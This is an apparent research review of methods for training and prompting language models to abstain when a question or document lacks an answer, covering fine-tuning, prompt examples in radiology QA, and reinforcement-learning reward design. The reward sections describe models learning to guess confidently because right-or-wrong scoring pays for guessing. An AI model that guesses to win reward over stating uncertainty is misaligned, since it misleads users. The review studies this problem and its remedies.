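R-Tuning, a 2024 method by Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, tests a model on training questions and marks the ones it gets wrong as questions about which it should express uncertainty. The labels therefore depend on the model. For example, a model that knows Apollo 11 landed in 1969 learns to answer a question about the date, while a weaker model that doesn't know learns to decline it.

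In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel use questions about invented terms, which they check to make sure they don't refer to anything real. Their training set has 11,151 questions and 31,487 responses. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B in 100 configurations each, running every configuration once with generic instruction data and once with some of that data replaced by their own. The 400 runs form 200 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differ only in their training data.

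The median gain on their own test of invented terms ranged from 1.36% to 26.46%. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in longer texts, it was only 0.52% to 0.61%, and scores on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.26% to 0.31%. The training thus seems to have helped mostly with invented terms.

This kind of training could also teach a model to respond wrongly to something new. The judge prompt in *HypoTermQA* (2024), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, separates responses that call a term unreal from those that admit having no information about it. Calling a term unreal is correct when the term is invented, but it is an unsupported denial when the term is the copper horse armour in *DeclineCraft*. A model that has learned to call unfamiliar terms unreal might make that mistake more often.

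*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a third way of choosing the labels:

1. A language model reads a public passage and writes six factual questions with short answers and supporting quotations.
2. Filters remove questions that mention "the passage" or make no sense without it, and a further check confirms that the passage supports each answer.
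3. A reviewing model decides whether someone without the passage could reliably answer. General facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. Questions about a product's calories, a recall notice or a current statistic get the label "IDK".
4. A model attempts each question four times, and the developers keep only attempts that end in a fully correct answer or an abstention.

The passage answers every one of these questions, but the training prompts don't include it. Asked when the Linden Street library is showing its film, the model should therefore say that it doesn't know. If the prompt included the notice, it should answer 7 p.m. on Friday. It should answer the Apollo question with 1969, but abstain if the prompt includes the notice and tells it to use nothing else. A label that is right for a question on its own can be wrong when the prompt also includes a document.

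| Source of the label | What the model sees in training | Limit it learns |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning: the model answered wrongly | Question only | Its own memory |
| *HypoTermInstruct*: the term is invented | Question only | Memory, for things that do not exist |
| *K2-Horizon*: the answer depends on an unseen source | Question only | Memory, for changing or obscure facts |
| Li and colleagues, first stage: the passage does not match the question | Question and passage | The document |
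| *FinRAG-12B*: the retrieved text is on topic but insufficient | Question and passages | The documents |
| Gong and colleagues: the description does not settle the question | Question and recording | The recording |

*K2-Horizon* also describes 6.48 million training conversations about long documents. A model wrote each question from a few short passages that had to fully determine the answer, and the developers then put the whole document in the prompt. A second set of 47,653 conversations requires combining several documents, and again each question has a checked answer. Both sets were designed to include only answerable questions, so the largest K2-Horizon model may have learned to abstain mostly on questions that come without a document.

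The model did learn to abstain on factual recall questions. AA-Omniscience tests this kind of recall, and its non-hallucination score is roughly how often a model abstains on questions it can't answer correctly. The score rose from 15.1% before reinforcement learning to 34.9% after the developers merged several specialised versions of the model, and to 74.7% after a last round of supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% throughout, so the model gave far fewer wrong answers without knowing more. The developers changed many things between these stages and don't isolate the effect of the abstention data.

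Li and colleagues' results suggest that abstention learned from questions answered from memory transfers poorly to documents. They tested two existing methods, Honesty and Calibration, that train models on questions without passages. On the ASQA test, Honesty raised Llama 2's abstention recall only from 58.3% to 61.1% and lowered its correct answers from 79.3% to 74.7%. Calibration raised recall to 63.2% but lowered correct answers to 67.1%. Abstention learned from documents transferred better to questions answered from memory. On ParaRel, a test of facts from memory, Li and colleagues' own document-based training raised Llama 2's score from 43.4 to 54.7, although R-Tuning reached 69.5.

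### Tracing abstention to single training examples

All these methods add or relabel examples that someone has chosen in advance. Training-data attribution instead starts with a model's behaviour and looks for the training examples that seem to have produced it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to abstention in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 64,000 examples from a version of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data.

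They first needed a number for how inclined a model is to abstain. They took 300 questions, mostly with unknown answers or false premises, and wrote a short abstention for each. The number, *f*, is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of those abstentions. An influence function then estimates how *f* would change if a training example *z* counted slightly more:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

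Here *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the example, and its gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows which way the example pushes the parameters. *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves, so multiplying by its inverse converts that push into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. The gradient ∇*f* converts the movement into a change in abstention. Calculating *H* exactly is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters, so Luo and colleagues approximated it.

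They ranked all the examples by influence and took the 1,600 highest and the 1,600 lowest, each 2.5% of the data. They call the first group "helpful" and the second "harmful". One helpful example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because she is fictional. One harmful example asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them confidently. Luo and colleagues then retrained each model from its base version, with the examples in the same order, after one of these changes to a group:

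- Deletion removes the examples.
- Upweighting doubles their contribution to the loss.
- Rewriting towards abstention keeps the questions but replaces the responses with one of 80 general abstentions.
- Rewriting against abstention replaces the responses with one of 20 statements of willingness, such as "I am fully ready to comply with your request."

Deleting the examples that the influence scores marked as harmful, or upweighting those marked as helpful, did not reliably increase abstention, and some changes reduced it. Using larger or smaller weights, or more examples, produced no consistent pattern. Influence functions describe the effect of very small changes in weight, so they may not predict the effect of removing 1,600 examples from a whole training run.

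Rewriting worked much better. The table shows abstention recall after rewriting towards abstention, with precision in brackets.

| | Original data | 1,600 random examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% (66.3%) | 38.5% (66.3%) | 43.0% (63.1%) | 49.0% (61.7%) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% (74.6%) | 47.6% (67.2%) | 56.1% (69.4%) | 63.2% (63.8%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% (72.5%) | 47.5% (72.3%) | 62.8% (66.0%) | 49.3% (71.7%) |
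| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% (77.0%) | 50.2% (72.7%) | 59.7% (70.7%) | 63.3% (67.7%) |

Rewriting responses to discourage abstention lowered recall. The choice of examples also mattered, since rewriting the same number of random ones had much less effect. Luo and colleagues used the kind of internal direction that Lavi and colleagues had identified, and found that many questions at both ends of the ranking showed some sign of being unanswerable. Choosing the examples furthest along that direction worked less well, probably because many of those responses already abstained, so rewriting changed little.

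This suggests that removing examples of unsupported answers from a training set may achieve less than correcting them. But the experiment didn't test real corrections, because it assigned an abstention to every selected question, whether or not the question had an answer, so some of the new labels must have been wrong.

That may be one reason the models seem to have become more cautious without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The paper's figures imply that OLMo 2 7B abstained on about 25% of answerable questions after harmful examples were rewritten, up from about 11%, though Luo and colleagues call the over-abstention minor. Its accuracy, which appears to be the share of questions on which it correctly chose between answering and abstaining, stayed at 70%. The other three models' accuracy also changed little.

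The gains were also narrow, and were largest for unknown answers and false premises, the two kinds of question used to calculate the influence scores. On underspecified context, the category that includes documents without the answer, rewriting the selected examples was often worse than rewriting random ones. An attribution study for documents would have to start from questions paired with insufficient passages.

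Early in training, rewriting helpful examples often raised abstention a lot, but this effect faded as the model saw more data, while the effect of rewriting harmful examples tended to grow. The fading resembles the loss in Li and colleagues' second stage, though here the model trained on abstention and ordinary examples shuffled together in a single set.

### What abstention training costs

The banking model in *FinRAG-12B* answered "I don't know" to 12.0% of the 258 test questions, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma 3 12B, which it was built from, and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. Its combined score for correct and complete answering fell from 0.964 to 0.936, and its citation quality score fell from 80.2 to 73.1. The developers changed much else in the training data besides adding negative examples, so those examples may not have caused the declines. The test set includes an unstated number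 of unanswerable questions, so the abstention rates don't show whether 12.0% is closer to the right rate than 20.2%.

Fine-tuning a model on responses adjusted to what it already knows has a similar effect. *Stick to What You Know* compares ways of making this adjustment. The version of the model that declined most often in a test of factual writing also declined the most questions with false premises or made-up concepts. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to decline.

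### How many negative examples

The banking developers' figure of 22% is the most specific recommendation in these studies, but it is the ratio of negative examples (17,795) to all other examples (80,853). Negatives made up 18% of the whole training set. Going by the paper's counts, they were all in the second of the two training stages, where they made up 46% of the examples. Mixing 22% evenly through a single training run would therefore be a different method from the one the developers used.

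Other studies used very different shares. About 4% was enough to change LTU's refusals by 17 points. Luo and colleagues rewrote 1.25%, 2.5% and 5% of their examples, in data that already contained some abstentions, and the effect generally grew with the share. Li and colleagues used 50% in their first stage, which made Llama 2 lose more than a quarter of its correct answers, but the second stage restored them.

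There is probably no single best share of unanswerable questions for training, because a larger share makes a model treat each new question as more likely to be unanswerable, as with the "no answer" option in the SQuAD readers. A bank whose searches usually succeed would therefore need a lower share than one whose searches often fail. The kind of negative also matters, since even many random passages may teach a model little about passages that are on topic but lack the answer.

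Consistent labels may matter more than the exact share of training questions answered with "I don't know". In the Google study, that share was 20% for Mistral, close to the banking model's 18%, but Mistral still rarely abstained, perhaps because its labels were inconsistent.

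## Radiology reports and the effect of one unanswerable example in the prompt

Developers can also put a negative example in the prompt, which requires no training. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) measured how one such example affected 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models.

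### Questions from doctors who had not read the report

The reports and questions come from the dataset introduced in *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022). The reports cover scans of intensive-care patients. Each begins with a referral, in which the doctor who ordered the scan explains what is wrong with the patient and what to look for. The radiologist then describes the images under "Findings" and summarises them under "Impression".

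Two physicians wrote questions from the referrals alone. One referral asked about heart failure in a 64-year-old man, which led to the question "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" The physicians then read the full reports and separately marked the shortest phrase that answered each question, or marked the question unanswerable. In this example, the phrase was "enlarged in size". The two resolved their disagreements by discussion.

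The unanswerable questions therefore arose much as they do in real searches. Word overlap between a question and a report is a poor guide to whether the report answers it. The answer to one question about infiltrates in the lung is "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities", which shares no important word with the question. In a sample of 100 answerable questions, 23% had a negative answer such as "No pneumothorax". A report can answer a question about a collapsed lung by ruling it out, but not by leaving it unmentioned.

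Even physicians found it hard to tell whether a report answered a question. Of 100 sampled questions on which the two physicians disagreed, 27 involved a disagreement about whether the report contained an answer. One question asked about fluid in the lung tissue, and one physician marked a phrase about fluid around the lung. They eventually agreed that the question was unanswerable.

### Four prompts

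Sinha and McDonald used the test portion of the dataset, which has 614 questions about 104 reports. The reports do not answer 154 of the questions, or 25%. Every prompt told the model to copy the shortest phrase that answered the question or else mark the question unanswerable, so abstention was always an explicit option. The prompts differed only in their worked examples:

1. The first had no examples.
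2. The second had one question with an answer in the Findings.
3. The third added a question with an answer in the Impression.
4. The fourth added an unanswerable question, placed last.

The question in the unanswerable example is about gallbladder stones. The report describes a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer has a gallbladder, and the only explanation given is that the report does not mention the information.

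The table shows averages over the models. The last two columns leave out Llama 4 Scout and are calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

| Examples in the prompt | F1 | Unsupported answers | Over-abstention | Unsupported answers, without Scout | Over-abstention, without Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 17.5% | 11.7% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Findings | 0.698 | 18.3% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
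| Findings and Impression | 0.706 | 17.1% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 11.0% |
| Findings, Impression and unanswerable | 0.693 | 14.3% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 13.9% |

Abstention recall went from 82.5% to 81.7%, then 82.9%, then 85.7%. The unanswerable example raised recall by about three points, but it also raised over-abstention by almost four.

Scout accounts for much of the drop in unsupported answers. A single answerable example raised its rate of unsupported answers from 26.0% to 40.3%, and the unanswerable example later lowered it from 34.4% to 12.3%. In the other 12 models, the unanswerable example reduced unsupported answers by only about one point on average and raised over-abstention by about three points. Unsupported answers fell in seven of the 13 models, while over-abstention rose in 12.

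On this test set, the models together gave 55 fewer unsupported answers but abstained on about 222 more answerable questions. This is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does at least four times as much harm as abstaining on an answerable question. That may be true in a hospital, where a doctor who gets no answer goes back to the report, but one who gets an unsupported answer might not.

### How one score hides two decisions

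A model has to decide whether the report contains an answer and, if it does, which words to copy. Sinha and McDonald call these answerability and extraction. The usual F1 score combines them:

F1 = (460 × (1 − *o*) × *e* + 154 × (1 − *u*)) / 614

Here *o* is the rate of over-abstention, *u* is the rate of unsupported answers, and *e* is the average F1 of the answers a model gives to answerable questions. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.710. Maverick answered more of the unanswerable questions than Sonnet (22.7% against 11.7%) but made up for it by abstaining on fewer of the answerable ones (6.1% against 12.8%). The paper's figures imply similar values of *e*, about 0.76 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Maverick.

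Sinha and McDonald split each change in F1 into two parts to find out which decision an example affects. The extraction part covers the answerable questions that a model answered under both prompts, where only the choice of words can have changed. The answerability part covers all the other questions. Adding the unanswerable example lowered F1 by 0.0126. The answerability part fell by 0.0127 and the extraction part rose by 0.0001, so the example changed which questions the models answered and had almost no effect on the quality of their answers.

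The effect of the two answerable examples is less clear. They raised F1 by 0.0136, and 64% of this gain came from answerability. When Sinha and McDonald scored the overlap of medical entities and relations instead of words, 73% of the gain came from extraction.

### Which answers the models withdrew

With the unanswerable example in the prompt, models abstained on 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. If the example had helped them recognise their poor answers, the answers they withdrew should have been much worse than those they kept. Under the previous prompt, the withdrawn answers had a mean F1 of 0.701, and the kept answers had 0.745. After adjusting for differences between models and for questions that share a report, the kept answers scored higher by 0.035 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.084), so the true gap could be zero. Three-quarters of the withdrawn answers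 had scored at least 0.5.

Ministral 3 14B was selective in which answers it withdrew. With the two answerable examples in the prompt, it withdrew 22 answers with a mean F1 of 0.083, while the answers it kept had averaged 0.676.

The unanswerable example seems to have made models less likely to answer in general. They withdrew 21% of their unsupported answers (73 of about 342) and 5% of their answers to answerable questions. A stricter threshold for answering would produce this difference even if the models became no better at judging answerability. A model that can partly distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions is already closer to abstaining on the unanswerable ones, so a slightly stricter threshold changes more of those decisions.

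There were also few clearly wrong answers that abstaining could have prevented. Without examples in the prompt, only 1.9% of all responses were answers to answerable questions that missed the correct phrase almost entirely. Many low scores came from copying too many or too few words, an error that doesn't call for abstention.

The choice of example may matter too. The gallbladder report might imply an answer, since a patient without a gallbladder can't have stones in it. Such an example could teach models to abstain whenever the answer requires an inference, and 73% of the answerable questions that Soni and colleagues sampled required medical knowledge. Sinha and McDonald tested only this negative example and didn't try a third answerable example in its place, so they can't separate its effect from that of a longer prompt.

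The unanswerable example's position in the prompt could also have contributed to its effect. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same examples to different places in the prompts of ten open models and found that predictions sometimes changed drastically.

In a second experiment, Sinha and McDonald improved the decision about whether to answer. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question, and otherwise replaced it with an abstention. They chose the required number on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. With no examples in the prompt, unsupported answers fell by 4.0 points and over-abstention rose by only 1.0, a much better tradeoff than adding the unanswerable example produced. The other models' decisions contained information that a single model's threshold did not use, though running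 13 models for each question would be expensive.

### Removing or replacing the passage

An earlier study, *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024), changed the document and put no examples in the prompt. It tested six models on SQuAD 2.0 and three sets of science questions, giving each model the right passage, no passage, or a random one, and telling it to write "Unanswerable" if it was not sure. The table shows how often two of the models abstained on questions that the right passage answers. BioASQ consists of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine.

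| Abstention on answerable questions | Right passage | No passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| SQuAD 2.0, Mistral 7B | 1% | 13% | 84% |
| QASPER, GPT-4o | 41% | 98% | 94% |
| QASPER, Mistral 7B | 12% | 84% | 70% |
| BioASQ, GPT-4o | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| BioASQ, Mistral 7B | 0% | 14% | 0% |

On SQuAD 2.0, a random passage produced far more abstention than no passage. The instructions probably explain part of this difference. Without a passage, the prompt omitted the instruction to use the documents, so answering from memory was legitimate, and many SQuAD questions are about well-known facts. QASPER questions often refer to "they" or "this study", which makes memory less useful. The paper's text says that random passages produced more abstention on QASPER too, but its results show the opposite for five of the six models.

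None of the six models abstained on any BioASQ question when given a random passage. The prompt told them to answer only "yes" or "no" but also to write "Unanswerable" if unsure, and they may have prioritized the first instruction. When the researchers removed the yes-or-no instruction in the condition without a passage, Flan-T5's abstention rate rose from 0% to 80%, although GPT-3.5's fell from 36% to 29%. The radiology questions are often yes-or-no questions too, but the models had to answer them by copying a phrase from the report, which may have made them less likely to just guess "yes" or "no".

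The science study also shows how a combined score can mislead. QASPER's unanswerable questions originally came with an empty passage. When Wen and colleagues added an irrelevant passage to every question, Vicuna's abstention rate rose from 57.0% to 91.7% on the unanswerable questions and from 30.0% to 43.2% on the answerable ones, which kept their real passages. Its overall F1 rose by 4.7 points, even though it declined more of the questions it should have answered.

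### From examples in the prompt to examples in training

Both studies show that the wording and contents of a prompt can easily change how often a model abstains, as did the system prompt used by Kirichenko and colleagues. They are weaker evidence of what the same examples would do in training. One negative example is a third of the examples in the radiology prompt, but would be a tiny fraction of a normal training set. It also affects the model only while it is in the prompt, whereas a training example changes the model's parameters, and later training can undo that change.

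Models can also generalize differently from the same material depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities that began with the celebrity's name, then tested whether it could match a description to a name. It was almost always right when the descriptions were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them.

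Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on an artificial language generally worked better than putting examples in the prompt for recognising new strings from the same language. Results with prompt examples varied much more between models, as they did in the radiology study. Neither paper tested abstention, but together they suggest that a prompt experiment can't even predict whether prompting or fine-tuning will work better.

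The unselective result in the radiology study is therefore weak evidence about training. One example can hardly teach a model a new way to check a report, but thousands might. Real passages in the training data helped Zhang and colleagues' classifiers rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones, although fine-tuning also often increases over-abstention.

In one experiment, a prompt's effect did carry over into the model's parameters. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a single maths problem that asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. They gave a frozen copy of the model two extra sentences telling it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not. At each step, the model being trained wrote 32 responses without seeing those sentences, and training moved its word probabilities towards the copy's.

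After ten training steps, abstention on unanswerable test questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, and over-abstention rose from 0% to 3.2%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored left abstention at 45.8%, so the missing information seems to have been essential. But training on another solvable problem raised abstention to 60.9%, which Li and Gu count as a failure although it is 14 points above the starting level. The model learned to abstain through the two-sentence instruction, which it applied to the payphone problem. The test questions covered maths, history and science, and did not measure whether the model would notice a fact missing from a document.

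Soni and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT models on emrQA, which contains only answerable questions about hospital records, and tested them on the radiology dataset. The models marked essentially every question unanswerable, even though such training should teach them to answer every question.

The length of the records may be the reason. They average 1,394 tokens, but the readers could process only 384 at a time, so each record had to be cut into overlapping pieces. Standard BERT code labels a piece without the answer as "no answer". If Soni and colleagues' code did the same, most of the pieces were negative examples, even though every question in the training set was answerable.

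## Rewards for guessing and rewards for abstaining in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own responses instead of giving it responses to imitate. Whether the model learns to abstain therefore depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the reward for a wrong answer.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention *c*. If the model's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* points on average. Abstaining always earns *c*, so answering is the better choice only when *p* > *c*. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring sets *c* to 0, so any answer with a chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

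Another way to discourage guessing is to give 0 for an abstention and deduct *k* points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero when:

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The two schemes are equivalent. Adding *k* to every score in the second and dividing by 1 + *k* gives the first, with *c* = *k* / (1 + *k*).

Suppose someone asks how long the Apollo 11 film at the Linden Street library is, and a model that is allowed to answer from memory gives "ninety minutes" a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so it beats abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, guessing averages 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. Penalties of 1 and 9 points would put that threshold at 50% and 90%.

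### The argument about tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests of language models favor guessing, as right-or-wrong rewards do. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that an abstention may score below a fair response containing made-up facts. If two models differ only in that one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses scores higher on such tests. Because developers try to do well on these tests, the pressure to guess persists even when they also train models against making false statements.

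Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because it loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. This is the rule derived above, with *t* as the threshold. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such tests "open rubric" evaluations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the paper published in *Nature*.

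Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks have to change, because the few specialized tests for false statements can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, since the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong drug dose, for example, does more harm than a wrong quiz answer. If the penalty is unstated, a model has to trade accuracy against errors without information about how much an error counts, whereas one model could be best at every stated threshold. They concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out hedges and clarifying questions.

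A harder objection is that the argument doesn't measure how much benchmark scoring has changed any model. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about rewards in training in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* In an early experiment, they trained three models on factual questions, once with a right-or-wrong reward and once with a penalty for errors. When they scored both versions with a penalty for errors on two datasets, the versions trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question.

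This mostly confirms that models learn what they are rewarded for, because the test used the same kind of scoring as the second reward. The penalty also didn't make the models good at choosing when to answer. In five of the six cases, the model trained with the penalty still scored below zero, so it did worse than a model that always abstains, which would score exactly zero.

### When the document plainly lacks the answer

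Kalai and colleagues' argument is about uncertainty in general, and their proof assumes that at least one possible response would earn the point. Under strict grounding and right-or-wrong scoring, no response earns the point when the document lacks the answer. A guess and an abstention both score 0, so there is no incentive to prefer either. Tests like SQuAD 2.0 give full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question, which creates an incentive to abstain.

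The incentive to guess returns when the model isn't sure that the answer is missing. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing in RAG when the search finds nothing convincing. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability *u* that the document lacks the answer, and would be right with probability *q* if the document has it. If correct answers and justified abstentions each earn a point, answering earns (1 − *u*)*q* on average and abstaining earns *u*. With *q* at 0.9, the model should answer as long as *u* is below about 0.47. If only correct answers earn points, it should answer unless it is certain that the answer is missing.

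When a document plainly lacks the answer, the explanation must also involve habit. A model trained only on answerable questions may keep answering when given an unanswerable one. This is a claim about how training generalises, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

Penalties for errors also depend on the model being less confident when a question is unanswerable. The reader that confidently named Billy Joel as the singer of "Angel of My Life", for example, would have answered at almost any confidence threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary confidence indicates whether an answer is right but not whether the question can be answered. A probe on the models' hidden states recovered much of the missing information about answerability. On real questions with false assumptions, classifiers trained on the models' outputs did little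 or no better than chance (0.50 to 0.54).

### What training on solvable problems does

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the habit carries over. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models on competition maths problems from a pool of about 40,000: the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so this reply never earned a point.

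After training, the models refused between 0% and 16% of the questions in three unanswerable test sets. Shi and colleagues report that such training could cut refusal rates by more than 80%, and call the loss a hallucination tax. The models had learned to ignore the instruction, much as Li and colleagues' models ignored "Not Provided" after fine-tuning on ordinary questions. The drop in refusals was far larger than the one or two points that Kirichenko and colleagues measured after Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, though the two studies used different questions and prompts.

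To counter the loss, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a condition or making one vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive numbers. The original says the list starts at 1, but the altered version doesn't. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 87% correct.

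They then replaced 10% of the training problems with these unsolvable ones and gave the model 1 point for each one it refused to answer. The table shows results without and with the replacement. UMWP contains unanswerable maths problems, and SelfAware contains questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. The last two columns give accuracy on solvable school and competition problems.

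| | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models seem to have learned to recognise unsolvable problems. If they couldn't tell these from solvable ones, a refusal would earn a point only one time in ten, and guessing would earn more points on average if it had more than an 11% chance of being right on a solvable problem. The smallest model hardly changed on maths questions. Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which fits most of their tests but not the competition problems in the last column. That set has only 40 problems,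 although they averaged the results of eight attempts at each.

All the training data are mathematical, and none of the tests in the table requires a model to judge whether a document lacks a fact. A missing number in a maths problem is usually easy to notice because the calculation can't be finished without it. But a model can still produce an answer when a contract or a library notice lacks the relevant fact, and the surrounding text may contain a plausible substitute. The gain on SelfAware shows that refusal learned from maths problems can carry over to other questions, but those questions come without documents, and many can be recognised as unanswerable from their wording.

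### Rewarding a statement of what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used the same maths data but also rewarded the model for explaining its abstentions. A user who learns that the notice gives no running time can look elsewhere, whereas a bare "I don't know" gives them little to go on. The rewards are:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
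| Correct answer | 1 | none possible |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

Correct formatting earns a further point. The training had two stages, starting from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from about 4,600 examples with reasoning and responses written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from 12 of the AbstentionBench datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, and about half were unanswerable.
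2. In reinforcement learning, it attempted maths problems, about 30% of them unsolvable. It wrote five responses to each, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

A small language model compared each explanation with a reference. It was stricter than o4-mini, a stronger model. In a sample of 174 explanations, it rejected 94 that o4-mini accepted and accepted only two that o4-mini rejected.

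Penalizing abstention on answerable questions raises the threshold at which the model should abstain. Suppose again that the model would be right on 70% of questions like this one if they are answerable, and that it can explain what is missing if they are not. Answering earns 0.7(1 − *u*) on average, and abstaining earns *u* − (1 − *u*). The model should therefore abstain only when it is more than 63% sure that the question is unanswerable. Without the penalty, the threshold is 41%. If the model can't explain what is missing, a correct abstention earns only 0.3, and the threshold with the penalty rises to 85%.

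The trained models' results moved in the direction the calculation predicts. Without the penalty, abstention recall on Liang and colleagues' test was 82.4% and over-abstention was 36.2%. With the penalty, recall fell to 68.1% and over-abstention to 20.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 46.1% to 57.2%. A half-sized penalty gave recall about four points lower than the full one. The calculation doesn't predict this difference, which may be chance variation between training runs.

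The next table gives the results for reading comprehension, the part of the test that is closest to questions about documents.

| Reading comprehension | Correct answers | Over-abstention | Abstention recall | Abstained with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, before training | 52.5% | 23.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 54.0% | 29.0% | 76.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 59.5% | 24.5% | 70.0% | 5.5% |
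| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 77.0% | 74.0% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on about as many unanswerable questions as DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, but also on more than twice as many answerable ones. The rise in recall from 2.5% probably overstates the effect of training. Before training, the model apparently abstained on 23.5% of answerable questions and almost no unanswerable ones, which is implausible for a model that abstains at all. The two rates may use different definitions of abstention. Five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's recall on the whole test from 9.4% to 59.2%.

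It is also unclear how much the maths training helped with documents, because supervised fine-tuning had already trained the model on questions from the datasets used in the test. Over the whole test, fine-tuning alone brought recall to 51.9% and reinforcement learning added another 16 points, but Liang and colleagues don't report the two stages separately for reading comprehension.

Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% before training to 57.2% after it, from which they conclude that the training preserves performance on these questions. A better comparison is the version trained without unanswerable items, which scored 67.5%, abstained on only 0.5% of answerable questions, and had an abstention recall of 4.4%. Including unanswerable items therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points, or roughly one correct answer for every two additional abstentions on answerable questions.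 The effect varied by subject. On world-knowledge questions, the rate of abstention on answerable items rose from 21.5% in the starting model to 39.0%.

In longer answers, a model can avoid unsupported claims by leaving things out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that strict rewards for grounding made long answers safer but less detailed in two small models. Rewarding only coverage of the expected content had the opposite effect, and rewarding grounding, coverage and relevance together gave the best balance.

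### Varying the value of an abstention

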